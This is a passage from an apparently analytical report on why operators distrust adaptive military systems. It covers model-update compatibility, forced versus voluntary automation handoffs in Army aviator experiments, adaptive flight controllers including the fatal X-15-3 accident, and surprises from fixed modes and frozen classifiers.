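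The test was a game in which online workers and an AI called Marvin sorted objects into defective and not defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the answer worked out for them, which avoided the risk but earned nothing. Marvin started out 80% accurate, so always accepting its advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where it failed, for example on blue squares.

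Halfway through 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update was compatible, meaning that it introduced no new errors. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. For others, the update was incompatible, and Marvin failed on objects it had previously got right. The compatible update improved the team's results, but the incompatible one made them worse than with no update because workers had to learn the new pattern of errors. Their results eventually stabilised.

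The game is well suited to showing this effect because workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, and their score depended almost entirely on their mental model of Marvin. An operator who can check each recommendation independently would lose less performance. A crew that rarely uses its system in real operations could lose more, because it would take longer to encounter the new failures.

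### Training a new version to keep old strengths

Developers can make compatibility part of training. They normally train a classifier to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct answer. This loss takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

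Dissonance equals the ordinary loss on cases the old version got right, and zero on all others. The developer chooses λ (lambda), the weight of this extra penalty. If λ is 2, a mistake on a case that the old version handled correctly adds three times as much to the total loss as the same mistake on any other case.

Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's outputs. The new version then learns to copy the old one's mistakes, unless the developer applies the method only to cases the old version got right.

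In tests of ordinary retraining on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, although the new classifiers performed better in every case. These updates were drastic, going from 200 training examples to 5,000, so routine releases may preserve more compatibility. With the extra penalty, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains made the new version less accurate.

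A weapon crew may want a more accurate version of a system even if it has to retrain, especially if the old version's failures were deadly. For a system that crews use every day and know well, a slightly less accurate version that keeps its old strengths could give better results, at least at first.

### How much newer models get wrong that older ones got right

Updated large language models also get many questions wrong that earlier versions answered correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small models on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions.

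| Update | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% |

Compatibility, which Bansal and colleagues define as the share of previously correct answers that stay correct after an update, was only 71–75%. The Qwen 3 update, for example, gained about 428 correct answers and lost 365, but overall accuracy reflects only the net gain of 63. Losses were much smaller on school-level maths problems, at 2.6–8.1% for four of the updates, though Mistral lost 23.6%.

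Some of the correct answers lost after an update may have been lucky guesses. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, checked for this by asking each of 2,000 questions ten times. Updating Llama 3 to 3.1 raised accuracy by 1.6 points but made performance reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions. Updating Qwen 2.5 to 3 raised accuracy by 2.8 points, and 12.7% of the questions got worse. The number of questions that got worse exceeded what chance would produce for Llama, but not for Qwen. Questions that the old version answered well also had more room to get worse than better.

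On the questions where Cacioli could detect change, Llama got worse at physics and better at economics, law and psychology, while Qwen got worse at law and better at the other three. A user who had learned to rely on Llama for physics would, like Bansal and colleagues' doctor, have been relying on it where it had become less accurate.

Commercial models show the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human and model grades of how relevant passages were to search queries, changing the model while keeping the instructions the same. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under one set of instructions, 28.0% of judgements went from right to wrong, and accuracy fell by about 20 points from just under 60%. Given that drop, the 28.0% must be a share of all judgements, so the new model misjudged about half of the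 passages the old one had judged correctly. Under a more structured set of instructions, the same replacement slightly improved accuracy.

Smaller updates did less damage. Only 2.3% of judgements went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, two of several releases between May and September 2026. Frequent small releases might therefore be easier on operators than rare large ones, as long as new errors don't build up faster than people can learn about them.

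Updates can also change a system's standards without making it obviously wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it examined made AI essay graders stricter or more lenient by more than chance would explain. The changes went in no consistent direction, so users could not have applied a standard correction to the next one.

Updates seem especially likely to remove behaviour that nobody explicitly asked for. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), which compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, 22.9% of cases got worse after an update. Large losses were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't mention as for those it did. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A staff officer might come to depend on a planning tool that always lists its least certain reports last. Unless someone had written this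 down as a requirement, testers probably wouldn't check for it before the next release.

These figures come mostly from small or cheap models answering test questions, so they don't measure how often an update to Maven causes errors. Not every lost answer harms the team, and incompatible updates do more harm the more operators have learned about their machine. If a model's mistakes have no pattern, operators never learn where it is weak, so they have little to unlearn after an update. They also can't contribute much by knowing when to overrule it.

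### Going back, or telling people

One possible safeguard is to send risky cases back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested this three times, sending back the 10% of cases that looked most likely to have got worse. Accuracy showed a clear gain in only one test, of 1.8 points, because going back also discarded some of the new version's correct answers. No single warning sign worked for every task and update. The safeguard also requires the old version to remain available, but during the essay-grading study a provider withdrew one of the models from accounts like the researchers'.

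Developers can at least tell users that the system has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which reviews earlier studies, reports that even an update notice without details can help repair trust after a failure. But it also reports that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. A notice that doesn't describe the change could therefore add to this misplaced trust.

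The content of the notice matters more. The hypothetical target-recognition system was right 95% of the time by day and 60% by night. If an update reversed those figures, overall accuracy would stay the same, but an operator who knew only that there was a new version might keep following it by day. The operator would know what to do differently after reading one sentence explaining that the system now works better at night than by day.

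## Who decides when the automation takes over

A new software release changes a machine between missions, so its users can read a notice before they fly. Adaptive automation can shift tasks between pilot and machine several times in one flight, even if its software has stayed the same for years. It may take over the radio when the pilot is halfway through retuning it, and hand it back at an equally bad moment. Operators may be reluctant because a machine learns or because it decides for itself when to act, so it helps to separate these two reasons.

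### Measure, estimate, switch

Designers of adaptive automation want to keep the operator's workload moderate, because an overloaded pilot makes mistakes and one with too little to do stops paying attention. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with three steps. The system monitors the operator and the situation, using signals such as heart rate, pupil size and phase of flight, and then estimates the operator's workload from them. It takes over a task when the estimate rises above an upper threshold and gives one back when the estimate falls below a lower threshold.

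*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists other possible triggers: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, a model of the operator, and mixtures of these. With an event trigger, for example, an aircraft could activate all its defences whenever it begins a certain kind of attack run. This is simple, but the designers have to foresee the event, and the system doesn't account for how well the operator is coping.

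With adaptable automation, the operator decides when the automation takes over. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot, which the pilot can adjust at any time.

### Where the loop breaks

The system's estimate of an operator's workload can be wrong. A racing pulse may mean that a pilot is overloaded or that he is frightened. Vogl and colleagues say that physiological signals are noisy and differ from person to person, and that models built on them often fail with new operators or in new surroundings. A system that misreads the signals may take work away from someone who was coping well.

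The system can also take over too late. By the time it detects that the pilot is overloaded, the pilot may have solved the problem, and the takeover is then one more thing to deal with.

A third fault is that a task can switch back and forth between the operator and the system. Suppose a system scores workload from 0 to 100, takes over a task when the score is above 60, and returns it when the score is below 60. A pilot is at 70, and the radio accounts for 20 of those points. The system takes over the radio, workload drops to 50, the system returns the radio, and workload goes back to 70. The cycle can repeat until something else changes.

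Separate thresholds for taking and returning tasks help stop tasks from passing back and forth between the pilot and the machine. If the machine takes tasks when the pilot's workload is above 60 and returns them only when it is below 35, the machine keeps the radio if handing it over lowers the workload to 50. But handing over a task worth 40 points would lower the workload from 70 to 30, so the machine would return it immediately. To prevent this, the gap between the thresholds must be at least as large as the load of the biggest task the machine can take.

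Another remedy is for the automation to keep each task for a while. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator in which the automation can keep a task until a set time has passed or performance has stabilised. The operator can't take the task back before then.

Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe US Air Force experiments with simulated uncrewed aircraft. Their system raised the level of automation when operators performed badly and lowered it when they performed well enough, but in practice the level mostly went up. Ruff and Calhoun think the automation's help made it harder for operators to meet the criteria for returning work to them, so they stayed at a high level, where complacency is more likely. They fixed this by making it easier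 for the level to go down than up.

Even well-timed switching can leave operators unsure what the machine is doing. In related experiments, people first assigned jobs to aircraft and then planned the routes. They did better when both tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which someone acts on a mistaken belief about the automation's current setting.

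### Adaptive against fixed automation

Despite these faults, adaptive automation has compared rather well with automation that stays at one level. Parasuraman and colleagues had people supervise an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle on a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets, rerouted the ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio messages and watched for icons that moved on a map. They had no help with the targets in some missions and had target-recognition software throughout others. In a third condition, the software came on only if a participant was missing too many of the moving icons.

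Both kinds of automation beat working by hand. With the adaptive kind, operators also detected the moving icons better and had a lower workload than with software that was always on.

Ruff and Calhoun's participants also performed better when the level of automation changed with their performance than when it stayed constant, and they preferred the changing level. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry and found that adaptive automation reliably lowered workload and moderately improved performance and safety.

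Ruff and Calhoun's participants did not prefer constant automation to automation that changed what it did, which suggests that people don't simply dislike such changes. However, liking a system in a simulator is very different from trusting it in combat, and the machine's timing may matter less than it seems to. In a follow-up with 24 people, Ruff and Calhoun changed the level of automation according to performance for one group and on a fixed schedule for the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly. Perhaps any change keeps people alert, whether or not it is well timed, but with so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

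### The Army's test of forced and voluntary handoffs

Vogl and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory studied how the switch to automation happens. They recruited 24 rated Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, for four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulator. The aviators had to respond to warning lights, retune radios, keep a drifting circle on target and keep fuel tanks at the right level, all at once. The automation could do each task about as well as a novice, or slightly better.

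The system looked up workload in a model that gave each of 192 task combinations a score. This avoided the hardest part of the loop, which is measuring workload from the aviators' bodies. The system could also project workload five seconds ahead because it had the script of the session, which a real cockpit would not have. It would also have given an exhausted pilot and a fresh one the same score for the same tasks.

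In the forced sessions, the system switched tasks between manual and automatic control by itself, and the aviators could not refuse or reverse the change. In the voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, but the aviator decided, which makes this version adaptable automation with prompts.

The researchers also varied the display. The transparent version had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let aviators partly adjust how the system made its decisions. The opaque version had only the switches. Each aviator tried all four combinations in a 2 × 2 within-subjects design.

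In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature had no effect. The effect size, η², is roughly the share of the remaining variation that the feature explains.

| Outcome | Transparent or opaque display | Voluntary or forced handoff | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | p = .002, η² = .35 | p = .205, η² = .07 | p = .006, η² = .29 |
| Situational awareness | p = .005, η² = .29 | p < .001, η² = .58 | p = .012, η² = .24 |
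| Trust | p = .098, η² = .11 | p = .002, η² = .34 | p = .131, η² = .10 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs increased trust, that transparency alone did not, and that transparent displays raised workload. They recommend making voluntary handoffs with opaque displays the default and providing explanations mainly in training or on request.

The experiment showed that aviators respond differently to two ways of switching. It had no fixed-automation condition and no fully manual one, so it can't show whether aviators trust adaptive automation less than fixed automation.

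### Trust, or where the pilots looked

The trust result depends heavily on eye tracking. Vogl and colleagues combined two questionnaire scores, the amount of automation use, and how much aviators looked at each of the four tasks while it was automated, counting more looking as less trust. Only one of these seven measures differed reliably on its own between forced and voluntary handoffs. Looking at the automated fuel task averaged about 26% with forced handoffs and 13% with voluntary ones (p = .049).

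The aviators' questionnaire answers hardly differed between the four conditions. They rated the system's performance between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 7 in all of them. If trust is an attitude, the experiment showed no clear change in it. The aviators' answers didn't match their behavior, which was also true of the 17 aviators in the same laboratory's other experiment.

In the forced sessions, the fuel task could return to the pilot at any moment, so he had good reason to check the tanks more often, even if he thought the automation was managing them well.

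Two other results make a stronger case for voluntary handoffs. Aviators scored about 84% on questions about their understanding of the situation when they controlled the switching, against 64% when they didn't. One question asked which tasks had been automated in the last round, which is easier for someone who did the switching, but they would have that advantage in a cockpit too. They were slightly worse at reporting immediate details, such as which lights were on. Their radio scores also averaged 69 out of 100 with voluntary handoffs and 44 with forced ones, though some of this gain may have come from the aviators handing the radio to the machine more often.

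The workload result is less certain. Aviators' own ratings of workload after each session were between 60 and 62 out of 100 in every condition. Only two of the ten workload measures differed reliably between displays: how efficiently aviators juggled the tasks and how well they responded to the lights. For both, the published averages favour the transparent displays, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Efficiency, where higher should mean better, was 0.76 and 0.83 with the transparent displays and 0.62 and 0.64 with the opaque ones. The paper also says aviators were better at predicting what would happen next with opaque displays, but those averages favour transparent ones too.

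Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of some scores before analysing them, so a sign error is one possible explanation. The display probably made a difference, but the direction of the effect is uncertain.

Other research supports transparency. The same laboratory's literature review, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), had recommended it. Johnson found healthier trust when users could see why a system was adapting and could quickly override it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, and that letting them choose how much they saw worked no better than a fixed setting. An extra panel may well take up attention during a busy ten minutes, but the Army experiment is not enough reason to hide a system's reasoning from its pilots.

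The researchers acknowledge several limits. The sample of 24 aviators was small, and mid-career pilots may be underrepresented. Transparency and control were all or nothing, whereas real systems offer many degrees of each. The study covered four sessions, but trust may develop over much longer periods. The desktop simulator had neither the motion nor the danger of flight.

### Letting operators do the switching

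Perceptronics Solutions (2007) compares operator control to a supervisor giving work to a human subordinate. The operator hands over a task when he chooses, and so stays in charge of the adaptation. He may also know things that no sensor picks up, such as that the next five minutes will be quiet.

People also seem to stick with automation longer when using it was their own idea. In the experiment with 17 aviators, Ranes and colleagues found that switching automation on unprompted was more strongly linked to sustained use than accepting a prompt (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.19). This could be because choosing makes people more committed, or because they choose to automate the tasks they want to hand off for a while.

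Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment that Ruff and Calhoun summarise. The same people supervised several simulated uncrewed aircraft under both approaches. In some trials, the level of automation for analysing images changed with their performance, and in others they could change it whenever they liked. They were slightly better at a separate task, noticing changes, when they controlled the level themselves, perhaps because managing the automation kept them involved. But they also took slightly longer over the images, which Ruff and Calhoun attribute to the work of managing the automation.

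Participants' choices were also strongly related to personality. Highly extraverted participants chose a level of automation at which the machine acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants chose one at which it waited for their consent. An operator's choice of setting may therefore reflect the operator's personality as much as the machine's capabilities.

Another problem with leaving the choice to operators is that they often choose badly. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, note that people like to decide when to use automated support but seldom use it appropriately. In their study, participants gathered evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Afterwards they could decide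 for themselves how much evidence to gather and how often to use the aid.

Once participants were free to choose, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still did better than in trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues think a short period of enforced good practice can improve later decisions, which would give operators freedom without leaving them to work out everything alone. The comparison with unaided trials doesn't prove this, because an aid can help people who received no such training.

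People may have used the system less because they distrusted learned systems, preferred their own judgement, or wanted to save effort. They also gathered less evidence, which suggests that at least some of them were saving effort.

### When nobody is able to choose

Operators who control when the automation takes over may be in no state to make that decision. They have to notice a prompt, weigh it up and respond, and an adaptive system sends the prompt when it estimates that they already have too much to do. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators accepted prompts more often when they were busier, so moderate overload does not necessarily stop people from choosing, but panic, injury or fainting can.

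Auto-GCAS takes the controls without the pilot's approval. Vogl and colleagues think forced takeovers remain necessary for emergencies such as an imminent collision or loss of control, but they want the system to give a clear reason and let the crew resume control quickly.

Auto-GCAS takes over based on the position of the aircraft and the ground, which a pilot can check, while the Army's system forced handoffs based on an estimate of workload, which is harder to confirm or dispute. Pilots can also switch Auto-GCAS off in advance, so those who leave it on have, in a sense, already chosen while conscious to let it take over.

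The difference between consent and veto matters most when the operator doesn't respond. A machine that needs consent will then do nothing, while one that the operator can only veto will act. Acting is clearly the better default for a jet diving at the ground, since a needless pull-up usually does little harm and a missed one kills the pilot. It is a much more dangerous default for a weapon, as Patriot's automatic mode showed in Iraq.

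Whether a takeover should be automatic depends on how long the human has, whether the human can respond at all, and how bad a wrong action would be compared with a wrong delay. A missile defence crew may have only seconds to decide and may be unable to respond in time, and either a wrong shot or a wrong delay could be terrible. Neither automatic takeover nor waiting for the crew is safe there, even with a better estimate of the crew's workload.

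### Losing authority or facing a machine that learns

The Army's switching system followed preset thresholds and did not learn from the aviators. Even so, when it moved tasks without their approval, they watched an automated task more and understood the situation less well. Losing authority can therefore make operators behave as if they distrust "adaptive AI", even when the system does not learn.

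None of these experiments varied learning and authority together, so we don't yet know how much of the reluctance comes from each. The evidence that authority matters is stronger. The war college officers in Lushenko's survey trusted fully autonomous systems less than those that shared control with a human, which fits the Army's results. In the closest test of learning, Berger and colleagues' participants gave more weight to software that visibly improved than to software that made steady errors, which is evidence against learning as a cause of the reluctance.

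Authority can't be the whole explanation either, given that fighter pilots accept Auto-GCAS. They seem to accept a takeover that they can foresee, that has an obvious reason and that ends quickly. Learning could make each of these conditions harder to meet. If a system adjusted its own thresholds, it could take over at a point where it had always left the pilot in control. But a system can adapt without taking over. An adaptive flight controller, for example, can retune how the aircraft responds to the stick while the pilot keeps flying.

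## Whether adaptive systems are harder to predict

Adaptive flight controllers let researchers study learning without any loss of authority. Such a controller learns in service because it changes its own parameters in flight, even if it changes only one or two.

Engineers want adaptive controllers for aircraft that fly in very different conditions or may suffer damage. Test pilots first flew them in the 1950s, but Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues note in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers* that such tests have been sporadic. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a few experimental aircraft.

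### How the same stick input can give different responses

In the usual design, a reference model, which is a short set of equations, calculates how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. The controller compares this with the aircraft's measured response and adjusts one or more gains, the numbers that set how strongly it corrects the aircraft's motion, to reduce the difference.

The simplest controller that NASA flew on an F/A-18 fighter in 2011 had a single gain for rolling. With its constants combined into one, the update law is:

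rate of change of k = γ × e × p

Here k is the gain, p is the roll rate, and e is the error (the desired roll rate minus the actual one). Engineers choose the learning rate γ (gamma). The controller adds k × p to the pilot's command, so a negative k slows the roll.

Suppose a stick input of 20 should make the aircraft roll at 10 degrees per second. A healthy aircraft has a damping of 2, which is its natural resistance to rolling, and 20 / 2 = 10. Damage then halves the damping to 1. Once the roll rate settles, it equals 20 / (1 − k). If γ is 0.002 and the controller updates k once for each second-long input, five identical inputs go like this:

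| Stick input | Gain k | Roll rate | Error | Change in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 20.0 | −10.0 | −0.40 |
| 2nd | −0.40 | 14.3 | −4.3 | −0.12 |
| 3rd | −0.52 | 13.1 | −3.1 | −0.08 |
| 4th | −0.60 | 12.5 | −2.5 | −0.06 |
| 5th | −0.67 | 12.0 | −2.0 | −0.05 |

Real controllers update continuously and don't wait for the roll rate to settle, but a pilot who moves the stick identically five times still gets five different responses. If the damping returned to normal after the fifth input, a sixth would produce a roll rate of only 7.4 degrees per second, because the controller would still be correcting for damage that was no longer there.

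To predict the response exactly, the pilot would need to know k, which depends on what the aircraft has done so far. A fixed controller's rule does not depend on that history, but it would leave the damaged aircraft rolling at twice the expected rate, so the aircraft would not respond as the pilot was used to either.

### A changing controller that felt constant

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Two of the three aircraft had controllers with fixed gains. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which it used on 65 flights.

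NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 also compared the aircraft with a reference model, but set its gains by a cruder rule. It raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the system was nearly unstable, and then held the oscillation below a preset size. High gains kept the aircraft's response close to the model's, but Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025) conclude in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* that this rule left essentially no margin for error in the gain.

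In most conditions, the MH-96 adaptive controller made the X-15's response more constant by changing its gains to compensate for air density. With fixed gains, the aircraft responded differently in thin and dense air. Pilots rated the two kinds of controller about equally for much of the flight, but preferred the adaptive one in thin air and during reentry.

Some of this constancy made the pilots uncomfortable. Lowering the landing gear normally changes an aircraft's balance, so pilots can feel that the gear has moved, but the MH-96 cancelled the change. X-15 pilots were used to pulling back on the stick as they slowed down during landing, but with the MH-96 they had to push it forward abruptly after levelling off, or the aircraft would climb. NASA attributes most of the unusual handling to the stick commanding a rate of rotation, a feature a fixed controller could also have.

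The adaptation caused some problems. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own commands could push the gains too low just when the pilot needed them. On two flights, the gain was far too high, and a fairly small stick movement briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 for a series of experiments. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the flight's accident to a motor in a wingtip experiment. One minute after launch, the motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on for the computer and the instruments, and Adams lost automatic damping in pitch and roll.

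Adams continued with the planned experiments. The aircraft drifted off heading and was pointing 15 degrees to the right when it peaked at 266,000 feet. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, it was soon descending at right angles to its flight path. The control room had no heading display, and a controller told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving at more than four times the speed of sound. Adams still had a good chance of recovering, but the MH-96 then began an oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The controller should have reduced its gain as the air grew denser, but the oscillation prevented this. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when one axis used all their available movement, Adams lost control of the other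 as well. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation started, and Adams died.

The original accident board blamed the loss of heading on distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and the breakup on the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues agree that the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they blame the pilot, Adams, much less for what came before. In their view, management should have required testing of the experimental equipment, the aircraft was poorly designed to alert him to the danger, and the ground controllers failed to warn him. They think he could very likely have recovered if the ground controllers had aborted the mission when they saw clear signs of malfunction.

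The controller also contributed to the accident before its final oscillation. Its adaptive gains allowed an electrical fault to interfere with Adams's control, and engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near maximum gain. However, Adams had apparently forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also describe an extremely high workload, so his forgetting is a weak reason to blame him. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) argue in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that the electrical, control and instrument failures substantially affected his decisions.

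Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated Adams's fatal X-15 flight with an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft lost control with their model of the MH-96 but completed the manoeuvre with a modern adaptive controller. They say that a modern design would have made every X-15 flight safe, but the simulation doesn't support that. They chose the fault themselves, and their model did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. The simulation also didn't test whether Adams would have understood his instruments.

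*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control. One loss of an experimental rocket plane isn't enough to estimate a useful accident rate, but it does show that an adaptive controller can behave well for dozens of flights and then respond badly to a combination of conditions that pilots have not met before.

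### When pilot and controller adapt to each other

NASA later tested adaptive controllers on modified fighters, with pilots flying through simulated failures. A neural network on an F-15 helped compensate for failures without advance information about them. Those flights showed that the technology could help after damage, but it remained difficult to verify. Ten F/A-18 flights in 2011 examined whether a simpler design would work and how pilots would interact with it.

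Hanson and colleagues compared three adaptive controllers with a non-adaptive one. The simplest used the update law above. The second added terms to slow and limit adaptation, because the simplest had over-adapted in the simulator when pilots made rapid inputs. The third also had an extra adjustable number for each axis to handle outside disturbances.

The researchers simulated damage by altering the aerodynamic tables in the flight software. One failure removed 80% of the aircraft's pitch damping. Another reduced roll damping by 117%, so a roll would build up instead of dying away. Pilots tracked a turning aircraft with a gunsight or held formation behind another jet, then rated the handling from 1 to 10, with 1 the best.

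When a failure left pitch damping low, all three adaptive controllers helped pilots get the sight onto the target. With the non-adaptive controller, one pilot had to work so hard to control the nose that he lost too much speed to finish the task. But the adaptive controllers made little difference to keeping the sight on the target, and both pilots who flew with this failure complained that all three were unpredictable.

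The instruments did not always detect what the pilots disliked. With the second controller, one pilot's aircraft followed the desired pitch motion about as closely as a healthy one. Yet he gave it a worse rating, 5 compared with 2 for the healthy aircraft with the non-adaptive controller, and noticed its nose moving in a figure of eight. He was holding the rudder and stick in opposite directions, which created a steady roll error. The controller adjusted its roll gain in response, although nothing was wrong with the aircraft's roll damping.

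The other pilot rarely used the rudder in this task, and his roll gains changed less. Two pilots using the same software in the same simulated failure could therefore end up with aircraft that handled differently. One pilot's account would then be less useful to another than F-16 pilots' stories about Auto-GCAS were.

The worst interaction happened in formation flight, with the simulated roll failure. The second controller had already reached the correct gain when air from the other aircraft's wingtip created a steady roll error. The update law multiplies error by roll rate, so the gain moved the wrong way as the aircraft rolled. Within seconds, the gain was equally large but had the opposite sign, which doubled the effect of the failure. The pilot entered a severe pilot-in-the-loop oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses keep making each other worse.

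The most complex controller caused a milder oscillation even when nothing was broken. Its extra parameter altered the pilot's pitch commands, and he and the aircraft were adjusting to each other at the same time. He said he had to "back out of the loop a little bit".

In *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)*, Miller (2014) describes another problem from tests on the same F/A-18. The controller, designed for NASA's Space Launch System rocket, lowered its gain when it detected unwanted vibration. When pilots steered aggressively to follow a path more closely, the controller treated their inputs as vibration and lowered the gain, just when they wanted a stronger response.

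### Simpler against more complex designs

The F/A-18 results do not show that more complicated adaptation is better, at least for the first two failures:

| Adaptive controller | Healthy aircraft | Aircraft with simulated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | Satisfactory | Small improvement, no serious side effects |
| With limits on adaptation | Satisfactory | Some improvement, one severe oscillation |
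| With limits and extra parameters | Worse, with a mild oscillation | Ratings as good as the others or better |

The differences between the adaptive controllers were small, and only two pilots flew the damage tests, so Hanson and colleagues make no general recommendation about complexity. But Miller reports that the F/A-18 controllers achieved improvements similar to the F-15's with a significantly simpler design. Simplicity also made the source of a problem easier to find. The engineers traced the severe oscillation to one gain and proposed filtering out steady errors so that they could not distort it.

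Having fewer adjustable parameters does not always make an aircraft more predictable. After the roll failure, the most complex controller fully restored the healthy aircraft's ratings for holding formation. Pilots might reasonably prefer that controller in an emergency and want it switched off at other times. Hanson and colleagues let the pilot select the adaptive modes, like an emergency system.

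Researchers have looked for ways to help pilots cope with the changes. *Complexity and Pilot Workload Metrics for the Evaluation of Adaptive Flight Controls*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues (2014), proposes a scale for rating the annoying side effects of adaptation. According to Miller, engineers originally developed the scale for Auto-GCAS. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes a system that changes the force on the stick to signal that it is active. Such a cue can warn the pilot not to rely on old habits, though it can't show exactly what the aircraft will do next.

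### Fixed rules with hidden modes

Automation can surprise a pilot even if it doesn't learn. On 20 April 1962, Neil Armstrong tried to push the X-15-3's nose down while an autopilot mode was holding the aircraft's angle to the airflow. Lorenzo and colleagues report that the mode opposed his commands. The aircraft skipped off the atmosphere and went far off course. Lorenzo and colleagues also think weak damping in yaw made control harder, so the mode was probably not the only cause.

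This happened in an aircraft with an adaptive controller, but holding an angle is an ordinary autopilot function. Adams had a similar problem with a fixed instrument on his last flight. The indications on his main attitude display meant different things in its two modes, and his responses suggest that he was reading one mode as if it were the other.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots and their flight computers in the 1990s, called events like Armstrong's "automation surprises". Modern cockpits have many modes, and some change without a direct command, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. A pilot may know every rule but not notice which one is in force. Ten independent on-off settings can produce 1,024 combinations, and a pilot will see most of them rarely or never.

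The second Patriot shootdown in Iraq involved the same kind of surprise, over which mode the batteries were in.

A fixed system can also become hard to predict when conditions change. The non-adaptive F/A-18 controller kept applying the same rules after the simulated damage, but those rules relied on tables that no longer described the aircraft. A pilot could probably have learned the aircraft's new behaviour with practice, because it was repeatable, but would have had to do so while flying the damaged aircraft, perhaps in the few minutes before landing.

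### Frozen models and unfamiliar inputs

A frozen learned system can be even harder to predict, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed this in 2016 by deliberately training a bad image classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to identify wolves by the snow. It would consistently label a husky in snow as a wolf, which would surprise anyone who thought its answers were based on the animal.

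An adaptive system's stated confidence may not warn the user that its answer is wrong. Suppose a program must label every object as a tank or a truck and gives each label a score. A common formula turns the scores into probabilities using only the difference between them. Scores of 8 for tank and 2 for truck give a 99.8% probability of a tank. Scores of −2 and −8 give the same probability, although both labels now fit badly. If the object is really a tractor, neither label is correct, but the program can still report 99.8%.

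Designers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but that check can also miss some of them. An operator who has used the program successfully for months might have no warning that a new camera, a snowfall or an unusual vehicle has produced inputs unlike those it was trained on. The program can then fail even though its parameters have not changed.

Operators may underestimate one difference between a frozen learned system and Auto-GCAS. Auto-GCAS can make mistakes, but pilots can relate its behaviour to a map, a flight path and a known recovery. An image classifier may label two pictures differently even when they look almost identical to a person.

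### Which systems deserve the distrust

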